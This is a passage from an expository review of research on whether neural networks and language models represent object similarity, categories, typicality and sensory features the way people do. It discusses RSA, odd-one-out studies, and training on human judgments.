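Bowers and colleagues argue that even a perfect score doesn't show that two systems work in the same way. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. They mainly criticize studies that test a network on a large, varied set of images and calculate one overall score. They want more controlled experiments, which change a particular feature to see whether it matters. For example, researchers can give a picture of a cat the texture of an elephant. People still call it a cat, so a network that classifies it as an elephant is relying on different features than people do.

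The material network was hypothetical, but Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues built real networks with the same problem in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2023). They trained one network on ordinary photographs from ten categories and others on copies in which the position of a single pixel indicated the category. The pixel networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on ordinary ones.

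For one of these networks, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented similarly. On the altered photographs, the RSA score between this pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities. In another experiment, a network that relied on small patches matched recordings from a macaque's inferotemporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

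The researchers created this coincidence deliberately by copying the similarities they wanted to match, so their experiments show that a high score can mislead but not how often it does. Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar coincidences are likely in ordinary photographs, because dogs and cats are more like each other than like airplanes in shape, color and texture all at once. Their argument is plausible, and this overlap is why fur and metal were so hard to separate from the kind of thing pictured.

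Bowers and colleagues also report that scores vary a lot between datasets. When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared networks with human brain scans on a new set of images, the match was much weaker than in earlier studies, and no layer of any network scored highly on unfamiliar objects. Even untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predict brain responses fairly well.

In a reply in the same journal, James DiCarlo and colleagues, some of whom developed a public ranking of vision models called Brain-Score, complain that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model. They think theories built on a few hand-made stimuli will explain only a tiny fraction of what people see. They are also turning some of the psychological findings into new tests, and report that some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data on one of them. Bowers and colleagues welcome the tests but object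 to ranking models by overall accuracy, since a controlled experiment is meant to show what changes when a feature changes.

Tal Golan and colleagues argue that large image sets and controlled experiments both test predictions, so researchers don't have to choose between them. They say large sets let researchers compare many models under realistic conditions, although the results may not show which mechanism is at work. They add that the failure of particular networks doesn't refute neural networks in general. Bowers and colleagues reply that they never claimed it did and that they also want to keep improving networks.

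Galit Yovel and Naphtali Abudarham propose running psychologists' experiments on networks. One advantage is that researchers can control everything a network has seen, which they can't do with a person. They cite networks that, like people, have more trouble with upside-down faces than with other upside-down objects. Bowers and colleagues reply that networks have about as much trouble with upside-down birds as with upside-down faces if they have learned to tell apart individual birds of one species, with as many pictures of each bird as of each face. People, by contrast, seem to have particular difficulty with upside-down faces even when they are experts on something else. This disagreement is at least about a specific cause, which an overall similarity score couldn't have identified.

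Bradley Love and his colleague Mok point to a more direct test, in which researchers replaced the activity in one layer of a network with transformed recordings of brain responses to the same pictures. The network still named objects correctly more often than expected by chance. Bowers and colleagues note that its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. They add that the transformation might turn the brain's information about shape into information about texture in the network.

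The replies make a good case for continuing to use networks as models of vision. But as Bowers and colleagues complain, few of the replies address the possibility that a network's high score comes from the wrong features.

### Whether different networks converge

If all capable networks came to represent the world in the same way, comparing one with people would tell us about the rest. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared representation, even when some process images and others text.

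The evidence depends on how researchers measure likeness. RSA uses all the similarities in a table. Another method lists each item's nearest neighbors for people and for the network, then calculates how much the lists overlap. In the example with the dog and the bus, people and the network agree on every item's single nearest neighbor, so the overlap is 100%, although the rank correlation is 0.89.

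Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures tend to give deeper or wider networks higher scores simply because of their size. They correct for this by randomly shuffling how items are matched between two networks, which shows how high the score would be if the items didn't correspond. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappears. Networks still share nearest neighbors, even when one is an image model and the other a text model, but the distances to those neighbors no longer match. For example, two networks may both place cats among a dog's nearest neighbors, but at different distances.

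*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that a model's performance is linked to its likeness to other models only when likeness is measured by the overlap of neighbors. It adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging to.

Ramidi and Scharp are more confident that there is a shared structure, but they deny that it must reflect a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments people live in. People took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text that networks learn from. So if ten networks trained on similar data all resemble people, that is much weaker evidence than ten independent results would be.

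### What a high score permits

A high RSA score is informative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a full table of distances, corrected for noise, captures the information that a simple weighted sum could read out of a representation. If a network places dogs and cats together and far from trucks and buses, such a sum could separate the animals from the vehicles in that set. A high score on a varied set of items, close to the noise ceiling, is good evidence that the network groups those items much as people do, and a reason to expect it to predict people's judgments about other items of the same sort.

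The score doesn't show which features produced the grouping, or whether the network uses all of them equally. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many small networks trained on pairs of tasks and found that RSA can mislead when some features dominate a representation. A network may compute both shape and color correctly, but if color accounts for much more of the variation in its vectors, its score will mostly reflect color.

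Low scores are ambiguous too. Multiplying one of a network's internal numbers by ten and dividing the corresponding weight in the next layer by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but it changes the distances between the internal vectors and so may change the RSA score. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for simple networks and finds that RSA reliably tracks what networks compute only when something about their training forces them to have one particular table of similarities.

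To test whether a network groups dogs by fur, researchers could show it hairless dogs and plush trucks. If it grouped the hairless dogs with other dogs, fur couldn't be the whole explanation, but shape might be, so they would have to vary shape next. Researchers could never tell from photographs alone whether the network would call Keil's raccoon a skunk, because photographs of the animal don't show what its parents were.

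## Object similarity in image and multimodal networks

An overall similarity score doesn't show which features produced it. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave an image classifier the odd-one-out task and compared the dimensions behind its choices with those behind people's choices. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used much the same method on two chatbots. The final versions of both papers appeared in the June 2025 issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Mahner and colleagues conclude that people judge similarity mostly by what objects are and networks largely by how they look, while Du and colleagues conclude that chatbots' concepts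 of objects resemble human ones.

### An image classifier as a participant

The classifier was VGG-16, a 2014 network that learned the thousand ImageNet labels. It can't follow instructions, so Mahner and colleagues simulated its choices. They took the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer for each photograph. They then used these numbers to find the most similar pair in each set of three photographs, and counted the third as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. For people, they used the existing 4.7 million judgments. The same fitting program then reduced the network's choices to 70 dimensions and people's to 68.

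Two experts looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension and classified the dimension as mainly visual, such as "green" or "round", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", mixed, or unclear. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third expert settled the other cases. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was smaller in CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions.

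Visual and semantic properties are hard to separate because objects of the same kind, such as foods, often share visual features. To check the experts' labels, Mahner and colleagues tried to predict each dimension from word vectors trained only on text, which should work better for semantic dimensions. These predictions separated the visual from the semantic human dimensions with up to 90% accuracy. This supports the experts' labels, but it is less clear that it supports the comparison with networks, because they also report in their supplement "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks" on this measure.

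They then tested whether the network's dimensions tracked the properties named in their labels. They mapped which parts of a photograph raised a dimension, generated new images that raised it as far as possible, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved. The results largely agreed with the labels.

The differences emerged in images that scored high on a human dimension but low on the closely matched network dimension, or the reverse. Some animals scored high on the human version of an animal dimension but very low on the network's version, which gave high values to cages, mesh and natural objects that weren't animals. A "string" dimension likewise included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

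The editing tests could not have revealed this, because they show that a property raises a dimension's value but don't rule out other causes. For example, a dimension that tracked a texture common to fur and wire mesh would rise whenever an animal filled more of the picture, so it would look like an animal dimension unless someone also tested a picture of an empty cage.

The network's table of similarities correlated with the human table at 0.55, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. A few good matches don't explain the overall likeness, because 40 of the network's dimensions were needed to account for 95% of it.

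To see which dimensions decide a choice, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recalculated the probabilities. In the earlier made-up example, the model pairs the dog with the cat 78% of the time. Removing the *animal* dimension cuts this to 27%, while removing *outdoors* raises it to 83%, so *animal* matters most. Across 10 million real triplets, the dimension that mattered most tended to be semantic for people and visual or mixed for the network. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions. Bowers and colleagues warn that a high score can hide this kind of difference.

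### Asking chatbots for the odd one out

Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, in versions from 2023, on the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Gemini received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received the objects' names and short descriptions. They chose 66 dimensions for both models to match an earlier analysis of people, after finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60, so the number is not a finding about the models.

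Human judges found most of the dimensions easy to label: 60 of the 66 for ChatGPT-3.5, 57 for Gemini and 62 for people. The dimensions also predicted an object's category well. When Du and colleagues assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories had the closest average, they were right 83% of the time with ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance.

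Both chatbots had more semantic dimensions than people, while VGG-16 had fewer. They lacked the dimensions for red, white and black that people have, but had finer categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. In some triplets where people judged similarity by redness, ChatGPT-3.5 used a property like being protective. Its lack of color dimensions is unsurprising, since it received only general descriptions of the objects, but Gemini lacked them too, even though it had the photographs.

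Du and colleagues call a model's dimension strongly related to a human one if the two correlate above 0.4 across objects. By this standard, 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart. The standard is lenient, because at a correlation of 0.4 one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other.

They also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. In regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places, Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity better than ChatGPT-3.5's or CLIP's did. Across the whole brain, on one measure, Gemini's dimensions matched activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and ChatGPT-3.5's about 60% as well.

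However, neither chatbot processed the photographs from the brain study. Du and colleagues used CLIP's vectors to estimate where each photograph would fall on the chatbots' dimensions, so the result is only indirect evidence about the chatbots. Gemini's advantage over CLIP suggests that Gemini's choices contain useful information about how the brain organizes objects, but doesn't show that Gemini's internal vectors are organized that way.

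### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that VGG-16 was trained only to label photographs, and color and texture are often enough for that. Chatbots learn from text full of statements about what things are and what they are for. Du and colleagues also analyzed SimCLR, an image network trained without labels or text, and found almost no semantic dimensions. The two studies' results for image networks are therefore consistent.

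The task also differed, because Mahner and colleagues calculated choices from a network's vectors, while Du and colleagues asked the model for an answer. Du and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2-VL, an open model that processes images and text. The similarities based on its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but those based on its image vectors correlated at only 0.42. The vectors came from the visual part of the model, so the gap probably reflects what the language part adds. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the two figures were much closer (0.51 and 0.49).

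Finally, the studies had different standards for a match. The best pairs in Mahner and colleagues' study correlated at up to 0.80, twice Du and colleagues' threshold, yet a close look at the images still revealed cages among the animals. Some of Gemini's 42 matches might also prove flawed if inspected the same way. Neither study found a system with the human mixture of properties, since VGG-16 relied too much on appearance and the chatbots too little.

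### Dimensions that many networks share

VGG-16 is old, and five networks are a small sample. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) analyzed 162 image networks in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They described each network by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other networks. Online participants then labeled a representative sample of 1,059 dimensions.

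Participants labeled 78% of the dimensions that recurred least as neither semantic nor visual, which suggests that they saw no clear pattern. Among the dimensions that recurred most, this fell to 4%, and they labeled 80% as semantic or mixed. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the other half, with 42% accuracy against 37%. Both figures are low, since guessing would be right 33% of the time. Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy was reliably related to how widely shared its dimensions were.

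This qualifies the finding of a visual bias. Image networks do have semantic dimensions, and these make up most of what the networks share. But the dimensions specific to each network contribute just as much to its overall similarity judgments, which helps to explain why those judgments differ from people's. Researchers might therefore make a network more human-like by changing how much each dimension counts, without teaching it anything new about objects.

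### Training on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, began with this kind of adjustment. They took a large image network and applied the same transformation to all its vectors, one that could only stretch, mix and shift the numbers. They fitted the transformation so that the resulting similarities would predict people's choices on THINGS. The adjusted network, or "teacher", predicted 61.7% of the test choices, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

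Human judgments are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used the teacher to simulate more of them. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters according to the teacher's vectors and drew triplets that tended to have two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave a probability to each possible answer. They then trained other networks to give similar probabilities. The error on a triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

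Σ p log(p/q),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for an answer, *q* is the other network's, and the sum runs over the three answers. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the other network's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the error is 0.33. It falls to 0 when they agree. Because the targets are probabilities, the network also learns which triplets are close calls.

To test the results, the researchers collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, covering three kinds of triplet. The table gives the range of accuracy across networks.

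| Images in the triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before this training, the image classifier ViT-B scored 36% on images from broadly different categories, barely better than guessing. Classifiers did very well when two of the images belonged to the same category. Their original training helps to explain the contrast. It penalizes calling a dog a fish no more than calling it a truck, so it does little to place dogs nearer to fish than to trucks. ViT-B's vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. After the new training, the lizard vectors were close to those for other animals.

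Chatbots seem to have a similar weakness. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that GPT models that process images agreed with people much more on similarities within a category than on those between categories.

The trained networks in the first row of the table score higher than people do, but this doesn't mean their judgments are more human than people's. The researchers compared the networks with the most popular answer to each triplet, which is more consistent than any one person's answers. The 62% measures how much individuals agree with one another, so it isn't a true ceiling on the networks' scores.

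Other results are harder to attribute to the scoring. On triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from less than 0.2 before the training to about 0.5 after it. The training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks had to learn categories from one labeled example each. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

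In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of concepts can emerge in a system that was neither built as a hierarchy nor explicitly trained on one. The networks weren't given the hierarchy directly, but the claim about training is generous because the clusters and the teacher's probabilities already contained a good deal of it, as the researchers point out.

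Networks can be trained on brain scans instead of people's judgments. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to match more closely how objects were organized in the scans, and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 43.7% to 49.9%. They also found that making a network larger is no substitute for this training. A version of the image network DINOv2 with 304 million parameters was much better than one with 22 million at recognizing specific objects from one example (86% against 75%), but slightly worse at broader categories such as *bird* and *clothing* (53% against 54%).

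### Learning to learn

Training on human judgments can make a network more human-like, but it can't explain why people organize objects as they do, since children don't learn from millions of odd-one-out choices. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) propose that human representations are structured as they are because people constantly need to learn new tasks from a few examples. A painter might care about an apple's color, while someone who is hungry might care that it is a fruit.

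To test this, they used a program that breaks CLIP's vectors down into thousands of simpler features, such as being a small animal or being made of fabric. Each feature became a task in which a second network received a series of images, predicted whether each one had the feature, and was given the right answer after each guess. Nobody told the network which feature was relevant, so it had to work this out anew for every task.

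This second network received images as vectors from an existing image network, which it first passed through a simple transformation learned along with the tasks. Demircan and colleagues kept only this transformation. They tried this with four image networks, including CLIP and DINOv3, and used no human similarity judgments in training.

The transformed vectors predicted people's THINGS choices better than the originals for all four networks, and their Levels choices better in 11 of 12 comparisons. They also better predicted the successive guesses people made while learning a hidden rule, such as whether objects were related to kitchens. When people were learning which objects earned rewards, the transformed vectors improved predictions for only two of the four networks. The researchers were usually more than 99% confident that the new vectors fit better, but this figure doesn't measure the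 size of the improvement.

Demircan and colleagues trained another network on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it didn't have to infer which task it was doing. Its vectors matched people less well in most comparisons, so practice on the tasks was not enough by itself to produce the closer match. The benefit also shrank when the tasks concerned textures and patterns instead of kinds of things.

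These controls are good evidence that learning to learn makes a difference, but weaker evidence that it produces human-like concepts from scratch. The tasks came from CLIP, which learned from captions that people had written, so human categories may have entered through the choice of tasks. A stronger test would draw the tasks from a network that had never processed language.

### Newer multimodal models

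None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and the most recent evidence from chatbots mainly concerns models from 2025. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Levels and found that they roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image networks, but did much worse than the networks trained on the teacher's judgments.

E, Du and colleagues (October 2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach multimodal models the reasons for people's choices as well as the choices. For each triplet, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time, as Mahner and colleagues had done, to find the one that mattered most. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained Qwen3-VL models to produce the explanation followed by the answer. The table shows how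 often each model agreed with people on about 454,000 new triplets, where the noise ceiling was 68.7%. Model sizes are in billions of adjustable numbers.

| Size | Untrained, immediate answer | Untrained, step-by-step answer | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

How researchers ask the question makes a large difference. The largest model did only slightly better than chance when it answered immediately, but gained 18 points when it reasoned first. Training then added less than one point. E and colleagues attribute this small gain to the richer conceptual structure that larger models already have. But all three trained models reached only about 57%, well short of the ceiling, so the training method may also limit performance.

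It is also doubtful that the models learned people's actual reasons, because the participants never gave any. E and colleagues inferred one dimension per choice, and they acknowledge that several dimensions may work together and that the written explanations sometimes contain errors. When they gave the untrained 4-billion-parameter model the dimension to use, its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. The model may have applied the dimension badly, but the result does not support the idea that each choice has one reason and that supplying it is enough for a model to match people's choices.

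Newer models don't reliably match people's choices more often, either. Qwen2.5-VL, from the previous generation, matched them 56.6% of the time before this training and 59.3% after it. Both figures are higher than those of any Qwen3-VL model at the same stage, although E and colleagues tested the older model on only a sixth of the triplets.

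## Typicality and sensory content in language models

Researchers have looked for typicality in language models by comparing the models' internal vectors and by prompting the models for judgments. So far, the prompted judgments match people's ratings considerably better than simple vector comparisons do.

### Typicality in a model's vectors

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used ratings published by Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. Together, these cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and fruit. They took vectors for the items from more than 40 models, but had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors outsiders can't examine.

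To see whether the vectors fall into human categories, the researchers grouped them with k-means, which divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to the average of its cluster. They scored the result by adjusted mutual information, a measure of how much an item's cluster reveals about its human category, which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model that learned by filling in missing words, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

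The 0.55 figure is favorable because the researchers used the human categories to choose each model's best layer, and the choice of layer matters a lot. They report an average of about 0.45 for the input vectors, which represent words before any layer has processed them, but their detailed table lists no value above 0.3 for these vectors, and most are below 0.1.

Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, such as *robin* and *bird*, and correlated the results with human typicality ratings. With input vectors, the correlation was below 0.2 for most models. Older or simpler systems did best. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013 and gives each word a single fixed vector, had correlations between 0.35 and 0.44 on the three sets of ratings, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The layers that produced the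 best clusters generally had even lower correlations with the typicality ratings.

A large modern model is unlikely to have learned less about birds than Word2Vec, so the measure may be flawed. Llama's vocabulary splits the average item into 2.2 pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' input vectors, though they report that the number of pieces doesn't explain their results. In later layers, Llama's vector for "robin" helps predict the next word, which doesn't require it to point in the same direction as the vector for "bird".

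### Whether models compress more than people

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress their categories aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. Compression here means describing many items by a few clusters, whereas in Sloutsky's account it means keeping the features that recur. They score a set of clusters by

L = complexity + β · distortion,

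with β set to 1. A lower score counts as more efficient. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster provides about which item it is:

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n,

where *N* is the number of items and *n* is the size of each cluster. Eight items in a single cluster have a complexity of 0, two clusters of four have 1 bit, and eight clusters of one have 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its cluster. Using fewer clusters lowers the complexity but usually raises the distortion.

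The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories at every number of clusters tested, but this was close to guaranteed. The human data are lists and ratings, with no vectors, so the distortion of a human category has to be calculated from the model's vectors for its members. K-means picks clusters that make this same distortion small.

Suppose a model places six animals along a line: the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the flying fish at 2, the trout at 7, the penguin at 8 and the shark at 9. K-means groups the first three and the last three, with a distortion of 0.67. The human categories, three birds and three fish, have a distortion of 10.67. Both divisions have a complexity of 1 bit, so the totals are 1.67 and 11.67. This difference is evidence only that the model puts penguins near trout, not that people gave up efficiency to keep nuance.

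The complexity term doesn't help the human categories either. It depends only on cluster sizes, and for a given number of clusters it is highest when they are all the same size. Rosch's 1975 ratings cover 552 items in ten categories. If her lists were of similar length, their complexity is close to the maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, because of how many items she chose to include in each.

If researchers ran k-means on vectors fitted to people's similarity judgments, the clusters would almost certainly score better than the categories that people name. A better score for a language model's clusters therefore doesn't show that the model compresses more aggressively than people do.

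The two terms also have different units. Doubling every vector in a model quadruples its distortion and leaves its complexity unchanged, so setting β to 1 weights the terms differently in each model unless the models' vectors share a scale. Across 13 models, L had no reliable relationship with scores on a test of general knowledge (r = −0.20). Shani and colleagues suggest that efficiency and ability are separate, but L may instead be a poor measure of efficiency.

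Research on color words uses a space based on human perception, and there people look efficient. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes a proposal by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues in which a speaker turns a meaning *M* into a word *W*, and a listener uses the word to work out the color *U*. An efficient vocabulary minimizes

I(M; W) − β · I(W; U),

where *I* is the information that one variable carries about another. Zaslavsky and colleagues propose that real color vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) explains that each meaning in this method is a spread of probability around one color, with a width based on how well people can tell colors apart. Shani and colleagues had no outside standard of this kind and used closeness in the model's vectors instead.

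Their conclusion about people therefore doesn't follow, though language models may still be efficient in another sense. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) argues that models first gain information during training and then discard whatever doesn't help predict text, ending up close to the theoretical optimum. This claim is about how models process text and doesn't depend on any comparison with human categories.

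### Asking models for typicality

Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to rate how typical each item was of its category. They compared its answers with people's ratings for 15 categories in Dutch and 11 in English. The average correlation with the Dutch ratings was 0.58, compared with 0.37 for the best predictor based on fixed word vectors. For the English ratings, it was 0.64 with younger adults' ratings and 0.60 with older adults'.

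Agreement varied widely between categories. ChatGPT's ratings matched the Dutch group average better than any of the 28 participants' ratings did for musical instruments, but worse than any participant's did for birds, where the correlation was only 0.19. When Heyman and Heyman repeated the questions a few days later, ChatGPT's two sets of answers correlated at about 0.85, roughly as well as people's ratings do from one day to the next.

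Better use of vectors also narrows the gap. The fixed vector for *orange* combines the fruit with the color. Heyman and Heyman describe work by Renner and colleagues, who separated such meanings by taking vectors from words in context. The resulting average rank correlation with the younger adults' ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.63 for ChatGPT. So vectors can contain much information about typicality that a single cosine between two words does not capture.

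Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the low correlations. *THINGSplus*, a set of ratings for the THINGS objects, reports an average consistency of 0.97 for typicality across 53 categories.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied statements such as "birds fly". It asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Across 64 statements, the correlation between a model's answers and people's ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Since typical members tend to have the features that other members share, the better models seem to have much of the information they would need to judge typicality. The weaker models don't seem to, so generalizing about language models as a group is risky.

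Models are also much more uniform than people when they choose examples. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name members of categories such as fruit, and compared the answers with published lists of what people say first. On average, each group's most common answer made up 75% of the answers from models and 34% of those from people, and the two groups had the same top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for fruit but only 3 of 828 answers from the models. Still, 92% of the models' answers were ones that at least one person had also given.

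The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. It counts only each model's most frequent answer, which hides any variety within a model, and models trained on similar text are less independent than 105 strangers. A model that nearly always names the same fruit could still rate oranges as highly typical, so naming and rating need separate tests.

*Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether language models can tell which events people consider typical or atypical in a situation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, only one of 28 combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.4 on both kinds of event. This was GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 0.43 and 0.51. The test covered events rather than members of categories such as birds, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 would do on Rosch's lists.

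### Concepts from descriptions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions because a word on its own is often ambiguous. A model saw examples of descriptions paired with words, then had to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers used the model's vector for the new description as its representation of *moon*. They mainly tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. It produced the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

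The researchers also checked whether the model was just copying. When its only example paired the description with a false label, the model repeated that label. As they added correct examples of *other* concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The similarities between its vectors also became stable. Their correlation with the similarities produced after 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24.

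These vectors matched people's groupings well. Assigning each THINGS object to the category whose average vector was closest gave the right category 91% of the time, compared with 78% for a standard set of fixed word vectors. The vectors also captured differences within categories, such as how fast or large animals are. Across 52 such scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

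They did less well on the odd-one-out task, predicting 52.4% of people's choices against a noise ceiling of 67.7%. That is a little over half the distance from guessing to the ceiling, compared with about 30% for the fixed word vectors, which predicted 43.5%. The model made the most errors where people seemed to be judging by color or texture, perhaps because the photographs showed details that no description mentioned.

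The results suggest that language models capture differences among the members of a category as well as the category's boundaries. Xu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test typicality, but a model whose vectors order animals by speed and size has a good deal of structure within the category *animal*.

### Consistency across tasks

If a person has a stable concept of a turtle, it should show up in any task that measures it. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. The three tasks were listing and checking features, choosing which of two things is more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs. The researchers made a map of the 30 concepts from each task, then rotated and rescaled one map to fit another and calculated how much of the variation it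 explained.

The human maps agreed closely, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium and the other data came from Americans about two decades later. The feature and choice maps shared 96% of their variation, the feature and rating maps 84%, and the choice and rating maps 72%. GPT-3's maps agreed much less with one another. The table shows how much of the variation in each human map GPT-3's maps explained.

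| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's choices | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

Most of the inconsistency came from the ratings. GPT-3's features and choices shared 72% of their variation, as much as people's choices and ratings did, but its ratings shared less than half with either. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may lack a stable conceptual "core" because it calculates each word's vector from the surrounding text. GPT-3 may instead have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

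The choice of concepts also favored high scores. Reptiles differ from tools in almost every way, so two maps will agree well even if they do little more than separate the groups. The human maps based on choices and ratings showed rather little structure within each group. A set of 30 birds would have been a harder test for both people and GPT-3.

Newer models' similarity ratings match people's much more closely. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.47 for items within a broad category and 0.29 for items from different categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 and 0.61, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 and 0.50. Within categories, though, the newer models scored only slightly higher than a set of fixed word vectors, which scored 0.80.

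In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 similarity choices from each of 77 open models, using 128 of the THINGS objects. Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. Models also trained on images did no better than text-only models, and slightly worse after controlling for other differences, but the study included few such models. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on a reasoning test. The models matched people better on items that are typical of their category.

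These newer results suggest that GPT-3's trouble with ratings was not a permanent limitation of language models. However, each study used only one task, so none shows whether a current model's responses reflect the same concepts across all three tasks. A model could improve on every task and still be inconsistent if its remaining errors differed from one task to the next.

### Sensory and motor features

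The errors involving color and texture fit a broader pattern. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant a word is, how large the thing is, or how easy it is to imagine. The other eleven came from the Lancaster norms, in which people rate how much they experience something through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts. The table gives the correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings.

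| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven other scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another on some sensory scales, including vision, touch and taste, but not on other scales, including most of the motor ones.

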